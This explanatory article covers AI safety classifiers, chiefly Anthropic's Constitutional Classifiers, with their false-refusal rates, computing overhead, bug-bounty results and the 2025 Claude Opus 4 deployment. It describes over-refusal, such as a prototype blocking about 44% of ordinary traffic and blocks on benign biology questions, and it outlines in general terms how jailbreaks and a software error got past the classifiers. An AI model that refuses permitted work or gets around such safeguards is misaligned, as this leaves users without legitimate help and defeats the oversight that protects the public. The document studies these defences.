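# The Computing Cost and False Refusals of AI Safety Classifiers

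## What safety classifiers do and what they cost

A safety classifier is a model that scores text for harmful content. It runs alongside the language model that answers the user (the guarded model). If the score is high enough, the surrounding software refuses the request or cuts the reply short. Companies that offer chatbots to the public use classifiers as a second safeguard, in addition to training the guarded model to refuse dangerous requests.

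The classifier needs computing power on top of what the guarded model uses, and it sometimes blocks a harmless request, which is called a false refusal. Both problems became hard to ignore with Constitutional Classifiers, a system that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, developed in 2024 and 2025. The system is named after its constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted content that Anthropic uses to generate the training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early prototype refused about 44% of traffic, and that its successor refused 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unguarded model and added 23.7% to the cost of running it.

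Classifiers like these are older than chatbots. Google's Jigsaw unit offered Perspective API, which scored online comments for toxicity. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) rebuilt it around a single multilingual model. OpenAI's moderation classifier, described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), covered sexual, hateful, violent, harassing and self-harm content. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta turned a language model into the classifier and gave it separate instructions for judging what the user asks and what the AI answers, a distinction the older tools did not make.

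### The path of one request

Suppose someone asks Claude how factories press oil from castor beans. The beans also contain ricin, a poison, so the question is related to a restricted subject but isn't about it.

The input classifier gets the prompt first. In Anthropic's 2025 system, it is a small language model with extra training for this task. Software wraps the prompt in a fixed template that explains what counts as harmful and ends with an unfinished sentence, "The dialog was". The classifier predicts the next word, and the probability of "harmful" serves as the score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the user sees a refusal instead of the guarded model's answer. The castor-oil question should score low and pass.

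The guarded model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chat products show each token as it arrives, which is called streaming. After every token, an output classifier uses the text so far to estimate whether the whole reply will turn out harmful. If $z_t$ is the classifier's raw output after token $t$, its score is $\sigma(z_t)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The stream stops at the first token where the score exceeds the threshold.

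One high score is enough to end the reply, and later tokens cannot undo it. In the castor-oil answer, a sentence about ricin in the leftover bean mash may raise the score. The classifier has to score that sentence before the model writes the next one, which could be a warning to factory workers or the start of an extraction recipe.

Other developers route text to their classifiers in much the same way. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a system that sends the prompt to the classifier and the guarded model at the same time, then sends each output token to the classifier as soon as the model produces it.

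Scoring the finished reply is easier than scoring partial text, and *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes it as the conventional practice. But if the product holds the reply back until it has been scored, the user has to wait. If the product shows the text first, the user may read the harmful part before the verdict arrives, as *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out. Partial text lacks context, and *FreoStream* (2026) attributes both refusals of sensitive but benign content and weaker protection against attacks to this. *SentGuard* (2026) reports that token-by-token scoring produces unstable decisions and frequent false positives. As a compromise, it proposes checking each completed sentence and releasing it only after it passes. Training is also a problem because, according to *HaloGuard 2.0*, nearly every harmful reply in typical training data is harmful from its first token, so a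 classifier can do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the reply.

Each of these papers proposes a replacement for what it criticises, so the criticisms may be overstated. Sharma and colleagues measured how late their own output classifier acts. They took 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts (prompts built to get past a model's safeguards) and cut each blocked reply at the token where the stream would have stopped. A language model judged the visible part to be already harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts. The software around a classifier can also fail. While outsiders were attacking the prototype for prize money, an implementation error let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply, and one apparently successful attack depended on that error.

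### Why a model that already refuses needs a classifier

Refusal training works reasonably well against plainly worded requests for dangerous things, but it is less effective against jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks use very long prompts, and others simply use odd capitalisation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's public announcement of its classifier system, reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded against a Claude model with only refusal training, compared with 4.4% after Anthropic added the classifiers.

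The 86% applies only to attacks that had already shown some effect, because Sharma and colleagues first removed every prompt that failed against a version of the model with no refusal training. A second comparison used a sample of prompts that human attackers had written against the prototype. A model with no safeguards gave a harmful answer to about 16% of these prompts. The researchers attributed this low rate to attackers rewording the questions until their meaning changed. Refusal training lowered the rate to about 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and input and output classifiers together to 0.5%. The last two figures come from the prototype, which also refused many ordinary requests, so they show what classifiers can do when false refusals are not limited. In both tests, refusal training accounted for very little of the protection.

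As an alternative to a separate classifier, Sharma and colleagues tried training the guarded model itself to refuse attacks that had succeeded. In preliminary experiments, this training did not generalize reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code. A separate classifier is also easier to change. When a new kind of attack or a new danger appears, the developer rewrites the constitution, generates new training data and retrains the classifier, without changing the guarded model.

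Anthropic aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, rather than all jailbreaks, in the domain of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain, so whoever has it effectively has a model with no safeguards in that domain. Anthropic was concerned about people with a basic technical education who could not build such a weapon alone. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's account of the safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model, explains the reasoning. Experts whom the company consulted thought that AI would add to the danger mostly by helping with long processes over many exchanges. The safeguards are therefore not meant to hide single facts, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, although they often do. A novice also can't check whether an answer is correct,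 so a trick that works now and then is much less useful than one that works every time.

A toy calculation by Sharma and colleagues gives a sense of why reliability matters so much. Suppose a weapon requires $N$ steps in a row, and a novice with an unguarded model completes each with probability 0.95. With the classifiers in place, the novice gets a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one, good for a 50% chance of success, the other 40%. The chance per step is then

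$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77.$$

That gives a roughly 7% chance of completing ten steps, against 60% with the unguarded model. For a fifty-step process, the researchers put the reduction at about five orders of magnitude. The calculation treats the steps as independent, which overstates the protection, because a real novice whose step fails can go back and ask again. The researchers present it only as an illustration, but it explains why they could accept some attacks getting some answers, so long as no single attack gets nearly all of them.

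### Missed attacks and false refusals

A classifier produces a true positive when it blocks a harmful request and a false positive, or false refusal, when it blocks a harmless one. The threshold determines how many of each there will be. The counts below come from an invented test of a classifier on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests.

| Outcome | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
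|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blocked (true positive) | 700 | 900 | 980 |
| Harmful, let through (missed attack) | 300 | 100 | 20 |
| Harmless, blocked (false positive) | 2 | 20 | 150 |
| Harmless, let through | 998 | 980 | 850 |

At a threshold of 0.5 the true-positive rate is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, and the false-positive rate is 2%. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 catches 80 more attacks and refuses 130 more harmless requests. Raising it to 0.9 nearly eliminates false refusals and lets 300 attacks through. No setting gets rid of both errors, because some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones. (Harmful requests are also far rarer in real traffic than in this table, which makes the false-positive row matter more than it seems to here.)

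The claim that a classifier stops 95% of attacks means little without its false-positive rate at the same threshold. Researchers therefore usually hold one error rate fixed and compare the other. To set the thresholds of the 2025 system, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives within set limits. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points for conversations with several turns and could be at most 5% for single questions. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals, it could rise by at most 5 points. A company whose customers tolerate more false refusals could have chosen looser limits and stopped more attacks with the same classifiers.

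A better classifier improves the tradeoff between catching attacks and refusing harmless requests. If a larger model caught 960 of the 1,000 attacks at the same 20 false refusals, the developer could keep the extra protection, or raise the threshold and give up some of it for fewer false refusals. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that the larger ones caught more attacks at a fixed false-positive rate. At a fixed level of protection, the larger classifiers generally refused fewer harmless chemistry questions.

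A larger classifier needs more computation on every request, though. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared two classifiers, each adjusted to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The smaller one needed about a third as much computation but let more attacks through. Inan and colleagues had earlier built Llama Guard on the smallest of the three available Llama 2 models, partly to keep running costs down.

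### What makes a classifier practical to deploy

Sharma and colleagues list what a safeguard must do before a company can release it to ordinary users. It must add only a reasonable amount of computation and delay. It must let the first token of the answer appear quickly and the rest stream. Its false positives must be rare enough that legitimate users don't become frustrated.

These requirements conflict with each other and with protection. A larger classifier makes fewer mistakes but needs more computing power. Waiting for more text gives the classifier more information but interrupts streaming. The 2025 output classifier built by Sharma and colleagues produces a score after every token. They found that the next-word method, which they used for the input classifier, was more accurate on outputs, but they chose per-token scoring because it made streaming simpler to implement.

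The limits on computing and delay apply only to classifiers that must act while the user waits. Anthropic also runs offline monitors, which examine conversations afterwards and perform better because they don't have these limits. They can find jailbreaks that the live classifiers missed and measure the rate of false refusals, but they cannot stop a reply in progress.

How much computing overhead and how many false refusals are acceptable is a matter of judgment, and Anthropic's researchers have judged it differently over time. Sharma and colleagues presented the 2025 system as viable for deployment. A year later Cunningham and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, wrote that computing overhead and the refusal rate had "limited the deployment viability" of that system.

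## The first Constitutional Classifiers and the limits on their deployment

The system on which the two teams disagree was Anthropic's second version. The first, a 2024 prototype, guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with input and output classifiers that Anthropic made by training that same model further. A model as large as the one answering therefore processed every prompt and every reply. Sharma and colleagues give no overhead figure for the prototype, but they later switched to a smaller model to reduce the overhead.

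The researchers put protection first when they chose the prototype's design and thresholds, which led to the 44% refusal rate measured on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. Very few people ask a chatbot about weapons of mass destruction, so nearly all of those refusals were false.

### The bug bounty of 2024

Anthropic then offered outsiders rewards for finding flaws in the prototype, through a bug bounty programme run with the company HackerOne. It invited 405 of the 800 applicants, including academics, experienced attackers of language models and some newcomers. About 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants had two months to get the prototype to answer ten questions about CBRN weapons, and they received a description of how the system worked. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak,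 here one that worked on all ten questions.

To tell useful answers from vague ones, the researchers put each question to a version of Claude with no refusal training and listed the details that recurred in its answers. A language model then checked each attacker's answer against the list, and the answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. For most of the programme, participants could submit once, learn which answers had passed, and submit again. This gave them more help than a real attacker would get, since a novice has no such list to check against.

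Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Of the 113 reports participants submitted, none had passing answers to all ten questions, and nine had passing answers to more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports. Only four reports had a passing answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest.

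Anthropic usually says the effort took over 3,000 hours, which is the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), based on usage logs and participants' reports of their own hours. They warn that the self-reports may have inflated the estimate.

It is less clear how well the result applies to a system that people could use. The researchers concluded that the best reports had mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, in which case the scores understate the prototype's strength. But participants earned the reward at half the detail and had no reason to add more, so the scores under the stricter requirement may overstate it. A system that refuses 44% of ordinary traffic also hinders attackers as well as other users, so the bounty could not show how much protection would remain at a refusal rate customers would accept.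 Sharma and colleagues list the "impractically high refusal rates" among the limitations of their test. Anthropic conceded in its announcement that a system with these problems might not be practical to deploy.

### The 2025 system

For the next version, the team trained the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model than Sonnet. They also changed the rules, training data and thresholds to reduce false refusals. The new classifiers guarded the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

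The classifiers also had a much narrower scope. Their constitution covered only chemical weapons, chiefly how to obtain, make and use the substances in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's most tightly controlled list. The team trained the classifiers to let through requests for help with an ordinary bomb or a phishing scam, which the guarded model would have to refuse by itself.

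In the test where jailbreak success fell from 86% to under 5%, the attacks sought answers to ten chemical-weapons questions. The team built a subset of 5,681 attempts from techniques it had kept out of the training data. An answer could count as a success if it covered a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answer, a lower bar than in the bug bounty. Even so, no single technique produced answers to all ten questions.

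Software had assembled those attacks in advance, though, and a person can watch what the classifiers block and adjust. In a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, four participants got answers to all eight of Anthropic's chemical-weapons questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. (Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later post, mentions a bug bounty that turned up one universal jailbreak. It apparently means this demonstration, since nobody succeeded in the 2024 programme.)

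To measure false refusals, Sharma and colleagues ran the system on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from Claude.ai's free and Pro users. The increase of 0.38 percentage points amounts to 19 conversations, too few to estimate the increase precisely. Anthropic reported that it was not statistically significant, so the true increase could be zero or twice as large.

The sample also covered only consumers, not companies that build on Claude through its programming interface. Chemical suppliers and testing laboratories would more likely be among those companies. In a separate test on 1,000 chemistry questions from real users, the classifiers blocked 3.4% of them beyond those the guarded model refused by itself.

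The 23.7% computing overhead is an estimate based on Anthropic's prices for its models. Sharma and colleagues also tried three ways of instructing Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier without extra training. All three cost more, refused more traffic and stopped fewer attacks than the trained classifiers.

The 0.38-point figure is for a filter that covered only chemical weapons. The team also used the improved method to train Haiku-based classifiers on the prototype's broader CBRN constitution, and these refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. When the team replayed a tenth of the bug bounty prompts against them, fewer attacks succeeded than against the prototype, so the prototype had not needed to refuse 44% of traffic to stop those attacks. However, the researchers caution that the comparison may not be fully representative, because nobody had designed attacks against the improved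 version.

Sharma and colleagues called the CBRN classifiers' 1.74% false-positive rate acceptable, but it is more than four times the 0.38-point increase they measured for chemical weapons alone. Part of the gap presumably comes from the wider range of subjects, because a CBRN filter has to judge questions about viruses and reactors as well as chemicals. The team also trained the CBRN classifiers on automatically generated attacks, which they left out of the chemical version after finding that the "harmless" examples among them were too close to the harmful ones. The two numbers also measure slightly different things, since 0.38 points is an increase over an unguarded model and the team reports 1.74% as a false-positive rate. The numbers support the view that wider rules lead to more false refusals, but they don't show how many more.

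### Claude Opus 4 and the deployment of May 2025

When Anthropic announced the 2025 system in February, it described using the method in its products as a future step, intended for models more dangerous than those it was selling. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about dangerous capabilities, requires a stricter set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), once a model can significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain or use CBRN weapons. Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its most recent model at the time, was far enough below that threshold not to need these safeguards.

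Anthropic deployed the classifiers with its next flagship model, Claude Opus 4. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, dates the announcement to 22 May and describes the new standards as a way to reduce risks that include chemical and nuclear weapons. The classifiers had a narrower scope than the standards. Anthropic states in a footnote to its account of the safeguards that they were at first "focused exclusively on biological weapons", and that it was considering whether to add some other CBRN threats. The 2025 paper had reported its headline figures for chemical weapons, so Anthropic had published no figures on computing cost or refusals for the biological-weapons filter it was deploying.

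Anthropic said it applied the safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not established this. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some proxy tests for weapons work, and some outside testers told the company that the model behaved qualitatively differently from any they had tried. Anthropic also wanted to have the safeguards ready before a model definitely needed them, and to start learning from their use.

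Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, alongside Opus 4. The system card for the two models puts Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 standard, which doesn't require these classifiers. Anthropic again cited capability, saying that Sonnet 4 had improved only modestly on the CBRN tests and did not come near the threshold.

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the production classifiers were smaller than those attacked in the public demonstration, and Anthropic had set a lower target for false positives. The company acknowledged that the deployed system might be less robust than the earlier results implied.

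| Version | Classifiers trained from | Harms covered | Refusals on real traffic | Computing overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CBRN weapons | about 44% | no figure |
| Improved method with the prototype's constitution | Claude 3.5 Haiku | CBRN weapons | about 1.74% | no figure |
| 2025 system | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Chemical weapons | 0.38 points more than the unguarded model | 23.7% |
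| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | not named | Biological weapons at first | "a narrow range of traffic" | "moderate" |

Anthropic's automated tests suggested that the smaller classifiers had lost little or no robustness. On a set of successful attacks from the earlier bug bounty, the candidate for release blocked 98.3%, against 93.1% for the older system that had withstood thousands of hours of attack. This comparison favours the new classifiers, because people had written those attacks to get around an early version of the old ones, and nobody had yet spent two months looking for weak points in the new ones.

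The same tests suggest how often the classifiers might block a biologist. The candidate classifiers blocked 64.6% of the items in WMDP, a public question set used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and 72.3% of those in the Virology Capabilities Test, an exam on virology. Anthropic presented these figures as measures of coverage, where higher is better, while noting that both sets leave out the most dangerous material. A virologist with ordinary questions of the same kind might consider such blocks false refusals. Anthropic offered customers like this exemptions from the classifiers after manual vetting.

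Training a classifier to block more attacks could also increase false refusals. In one experiment, Anthropic took attacks from the first half of an earlier round of testing, had a language model write many variations on them, and trained the classifier on the results. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false-positive rate on graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected that training on more harmless examples from advanced biology would probably lower that rate.

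### How far the costs held deployment back

The prototype's developers called its refusal rate impractical, and Anthropic gave both the refusals and the computing cost as reasons such a system might not be deployable.

It is harder to tell whether computing cost and false refusals limited the deployment of the 2025 system, because Anthropic gave other reasons for most of the limits. Anthropic announced the system in February but did not deploy it until the release of Opus 4, more than three months later. In February it said it was still working to reduce refusals and computing cost, but it never said it was waiting for those reductions. Under its own policy, no model on sale needed the classifiers yet, which explains the delay well enough.

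Anthropic's stated reason for choosing Opus 4 over Sonnet 4 was also capability, but cost may also have influenced the decision. Anthropic was already applying the safeguards to Opus 4 without being sure that it needed them, and if classifiers had cost nothing and never refused a harmless question, the company would have had little reason to leave them off Sonnet 4. It also reserved the right to return Opus 4 to the older standard if further tests showed that the model was safe enough, which suggests that the new safeguards were not free. That expense may have come from the ASL-3 standard's security measures against theft of the model rather than from the classifiers. The role of cost is an inference, since nothing that Anthropic published in May 2025 gives it as a reason for leaving a model out.

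Anthropic also explained why it restricted the classifiers to biological weapons. It aimed them at the threats that it and its outside experts considered most serious. It added that a narrow target gives people less reason to look for jailbreaks, since fewer legitimate users run into the classifiers. That second reason is partly about false refusals. The 1.74% rate for the full CBRN range also supports a narrow target, and Anthropic probably considered it, but the company did not cite it.

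There is much better evidence that computing cost affected how strong the classifiers were. Anthropic chose smaller classifiers and a stricter limit on false positives, and accepted that protection might suffer. It listed "more sophisticated and resource-intensive classification systems" among the measures it might turn to if jailbreaks became too common, so it evidently believed that using more computing power could improve protection and had decided not to do so yet. It already planned to upgrade the classifiers to more capable models.

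Anthropic also made a general argument of this kind when it explained how it interpreted its own policy, which requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. The company decided that this didn't require every attack to fail, because such a standard would demand measures whose drawbacks were out of proportion to their benefits. It aimed instead to put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely misuse, and expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would still be available on perhaps one day in every five to ten, or fewer. Anthropic didn't say explicitly that it had made the production classifiers small to save computing power, but it is hard to think of another reason.

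The two papers reach opposite verdicts on the same figures. Sharma and colleagues called the 2025 system viable by their own list of deployment requirements, which set no numerical thresholds, so almost any figure well below the prototype's could have met them. Cunningham and colleagues give their verdict in a single sentence and don't name a model that went without classifiers, or a harm that Anthropic left uncovered, because of the cost. In the post accompanying the later paper, Anthropic used the milder word "tradeoffs" for the classifiers making the models more expensive to use and frustrating some users. Each team was also presenting a new system, which gave the first a reason to call its costs modest and the second a reason to call its predecessor's costs a problem.

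The verdicts are compatible if "viable" means that it was practical for Anthropic to run such classifiers on one flagship model against one kind of weapon, and "limited" means that it would have hesitated to run them everywhere. That reading fits the events of May 2025. Anthropic put a version of the technique into service within four months of announcing it, so cost and refusals did not keep it out of use.

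Refusals seem to have been less of an obstacle by then than the 0.38 points suggest. Cunningham and colleagues report that their own implementation of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic in its first week of deployment, about a fifth of the 0.38 points they cite against that design. This implementation used a classifier based on Claude 3.5 Haiku for inputs and a still smaller model for outputs. An average that low can hide frequent refusals for biologists and chemists, but false refusals had become rare for ordinary customers. The computing cost is the more convincing part of the complaint, because the company paid it on every request, including the vast majority that had nothing to do with weapons.

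## Where the computing cost comes from

Most of the computing cost comes from processing the user's prompt a second time. The average prompt to Claude is much longer than the reply, and the input classifier must process all of it, even when the request is harmless. Sharma and colleagues explain in an appendix how they calculated the 23.7% figure, and readers can repeat the calculation using Anthropic's public prices.

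### The calculation behind 23.7%

The researchers drew 1,000 pairs of prompts and replies at random from Claude.ai traffic. The prompts averaged $N$ = 19,323 tokens and the replies $M$ = 607. The average prompt is about 14,500 English words long, so prompts presumably include earlier turns and uploaded documents as well as the latest question.

The input classifier processes the $N$ prompt tokens and produces one token, its verdict. The output classifier processes the $M$ reply tokens and produces none. If $p$ is the price of an input token and $q$ the price of an output token, with subscript $c$ for the classifiers and $g$ for the guarded model, the overhead is

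$$\frac{p_c\,(N + M) + q_c}{p_g\,N + q_g\,M}.$$

The paper dates from January 2025. *Claude 3.5 Haiku*, Willison's blog post about that model's launch in November 2024, lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* page from later in 2025 lists the same prices, so they almost certainly applied in January. Haiku launched at $1 and $5, which Anthropic cut to $0.80 and $4 on 3 December 2024 (*Claude 3.5 Haiku on AWS Trainium2 and model distillation in Amazon Bedrock*). Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens because a model can process a whole prompt at once but has to write its reply one token at a time.

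The costs below are arithmetic from these token counts and prices, not figures that Anthropic published.

| Step | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model processes the prompt | 19,323 | $3.00 | $0.0580 |
| Guarded model writes the reply | 607 | $15.00 | $0.0091 |
| Input classifier processes the prompt | 19,323 | $0.80 | $0.0155 |
| Input classifier gives its verdict | 1 | $4.00 | $0.000004 |
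| Output classifier processes the reply | 607 | $0.80 | $0.0005 |

The guarded model costs $0.0671 per request and the classifiers add $0.0159, an overhead of 23.8%. The published figure is 23.7%, which may have been truncated from 23.78% instead of rounded. Processing the prompt accounts for about 97% of the classifiers' cost.

At Haiku's launch price, the same formula gives 29.7%. The researchers evidently used the reduced price, so a price cut lowered the overhead by a fifth with no change to the classifiers. Prices also include a profit margin. If Anthropic earned a different margin on Haiku than on Sonnet, the true share of computing power would differ from 23.7%.

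The overhead also depends on the lengths of the prompt and reply. For a 100-token question with a 607-token reply, the formula gives 6%, because generating the reply accounts for most of the cost. For very long prompts, the overhead approaches 26.7%, the ratio of Haiku's input price to Sonnet's. Claude.ai's average is close to that upper limit.

### The size of the classifier

Because the classifiers process nearly the same text as the guarded model, the overhead is roughly proportional to the classifier's price divided by the guarded model's price. These results are also calculated, and all assume the Claude.ai traffic of the 2025 paper.

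| Guarded model | Classifiers | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning step by step | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.2% |

The 89% figure is a rough guide to how much computation the 2024 prototype needed, since its classifiers were as large as the model they guarded. The figure is below 100% because the classifiers generate very little text, and generating text takes the most computation.

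In May 2025, Anthropic put classifiers on Opus 4 but not on Sonnet 4. Opus 4 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, five times as much as Sonnet 4. The same classifiers would therefore have added about 5% to the cost of Opus 4 and 24% to the cost of Sonnet 4. This difference makes it more plausible that cost, as well as capability, influenced the decision.

The last row uses a later edition of Anthropic's *Pricing*, which lists Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and Opus 5.5 at $4. The pairing is hypothetical, but it shows that the 2025 overhead is a poor guide to what a small classifier would add to a large model now. The later methods also reduce the computation itself. A cascade runs the more compute-intensive classifier only on suspicious exchanges, and a linear probe reuses activations that the guarded model has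 already computed. The system that combines them uses 3.5% of the older design's compute, which would be roughly 1% of the guarded model's.

### Prompted classifiers and step-by-step reasoning

Sharma and colleagues made three untrained classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with a different prompt. One prompt had only instructions, another also had 32 worked examples, and the third had instructions to reason step by step before answering.

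The formula gives 89% for a model of that size whether it is a trained classifier or only given instructions, because training doesn't change the cost of running a model. Training saves money because it can make a small model better at the job than a large model without that training. The researchers' comparison changed both size and training, so it doesn't show how well a prompted Haiku would have done.

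The worked examples appear to add no computing cost only because the researchers assumed that the fixed part of the prompt was cached, meaning that the system had stored the results of processing it. Anthropic charges customers a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens. At that rate, the examples would add another 14 percentage points if they took up 16,000 tokens for each of the two classifiers. The assumption hardly matters for the trained Haiku classifier, since a cached template of 1,000 tokens would add about 0.1 points.

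Step-by-step reasoning costs more because the classifier has to write its reasoning out. The input classifier wrote an average of 233 tokens of reasoning, and the output classifier wrote 250. At Sonnet's output price, these tokens cost $0.0072 per request and raise the overhead to 100%, meaning the classifiers cost as much as the model they guard. Reasoning triples the cost of the output classifier alone, because the 250 tokens it writes cost twice as much as the 607 it reads.

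*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) gives a far higher estimate. It proposes a single-pass classifier and estimates that a reasoning classifier needs at least $|c| + 1$ times as much computation, where $|c|$ is the number of reasoning tokens. For Anthropic's input classifier, that would be a factor of more than 230. The estimate assumes that the classifier reprocesses the whole text for every token it writes. A system that stores its earlier results only has to process the new token, which is why Anthropic's prices imply a cost increase of only about 6% for that classifier.

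The argument is more convincing for streaming, because a reasoning classifier that checks a reply after every sentence needs a new chain of reasoning each time. If a 607-token reply has 25 sentences and each check takes 250 tokens of reasoning, the checks cost $0.094 at Sonnet's output price, more than the $0.067 cost of the guarded model.

OpenAI uses a reasoning classifier in its own products even though it takes a lot of compute. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, which announces a reasoning classifier that outside developers can run, OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. If the guarded models used the rest, safety reasoning added up to about 19% to their compute. OpenAI limited this partly by using small, fast classifiers to select the content that the reasoning model should review in areas such as biology. A reasoning classifier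 is attractive because it works directly from a written policy, but OpenAI acknowledges in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better.

### How the value head avoids writing

Anthropic's 2025 output classifier uses a value head, a small component that replaces the part of a language model that chooses the next word, so it produces no tokens.

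As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers at each token, called activations, which represent the text so far. To write, the model converts the latest activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A value head converts the activations $h_t$ at token $t$ into a single number instead:

$$z_t = w \cdot h_t + b,$$

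where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The software compares $\sigma(z_t)$ with the threshold. The classifier stores its activations as it goes, so each new token of the reply needs processing only once.

To train the classifier on a reply of $T$ tokens, Sharma and colleagues minimised

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y, p_t).$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, $p_t$ is the prediction after $t$ tokens, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ (binary cross-entropy) grows as $p_t$ moves away from $y$. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word and acts as a regulariser.

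In use, the highest score so far determines whether the stream stops. Setting $p_t$ to the maximum of all scores up to token $t$ matches this, but it can make training unstable because only the highest-scoring token affects it. Over the first three-quarters of training, the researchers therefore shifted $p_t$ gradually from each token's own score to the maximum.

The value head saves only one output token, worth $0.000004, when the classifier checks complete replies, as the cost formula assumes. It saves much more when the classifier checks replies as they stream. The next-word method puts a question to the classifier at the end of the text, so checking after every token means processing that question 607 times. If the question is 80 tokens long, this adds about 48,600 input tokens and 607 verdicts, which cost about $0.041 at Haiku's prices, even if reading the rest of the text from the cache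 is free. That is over 60% of the guarded model's cost, compared with less than 1% for the value head.

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard works in a similar way. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, it has one classification head for prompts and another for replies. The reply head labels each token safe, unsafe or potentially controversial.

### Caching and memory

The formula counts every prompt token at full price, but in a long conversation most of the prompt repeats earlier turns, which a system can cache. If 90% of the prompt tokens come from the cache at a tenth of the price, the guarded model costs $0.020 per request instead of $0.067, ignoring the surcharge for writing to the cache. The overhead falls to 17% if the classifiers cache the conversation too, but rises to 79% if they don't, because they still process everything at full price.

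Anthropic's template for the input classifier allows such caching in principle. The instructions come first, then the conversation, then the closing question, so only the new turn and the question need processing. But the classifier can't use the guarded model's cache, because the two models compute different activations. It needs memory for its own weights and cache, and a streaming output classifier must keep its cache while the guarded model is writing. The formula doesn't count this memory separately.

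A later measurement suggests that checking replies takes much more computation than the formula implies. Cunningham and colleagues compared a version of the older design, which used a Haiku-based classifier for prompts and a smaller one for replies, with a single Haiku-based classifier that checked both. The formula predicts that switching to the single classifier would increase computation by at most 3%, even if the smaller classifier had used none. They reported an increase of about 50%, which they attribute to using a Haiku-sized model on the replies.

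Streaming is probably part of the explanation. The classifier receives the reply in small batches, so it loses much of the efficiency of processing a long text at once. If reading a streamed reply token took as much computation as writing a token, the increase would be 16%. If three-quarters of the prompt tokens also came from the cache, it would reach 50%. Longer replies could have the same effect, so these figures don't establish that streaming is the cause. The 97% share for prompts results from the formula's assumptions, and in a live system with good caching, replies may account for a substantial part of the computation.

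### Delay

Users notice a classifier's delay rather than its computation, and the two can change independently. *SentGuard* compares three schedules for a classifier that takes 36 milliseconds (ms) per check, on a reply of 16 chunks of about ten tokens each. If the guarded model pauses for a check after every chunk, the delays add up to 576 ms. A single check at the end adds 36 ms, but the system has no verdict until the reply is complete. If the guarded model writes the next chunk while the classifier checks the last one, usually only the final check adds to the delay. Even at 320 tokens per second, when the guarded model writes slightly faster than the classifier checks, the total delay is 102.5 ms. The overlapping schedule reduces delay but not computation, because it makes the same 16 checks as the pausing one.

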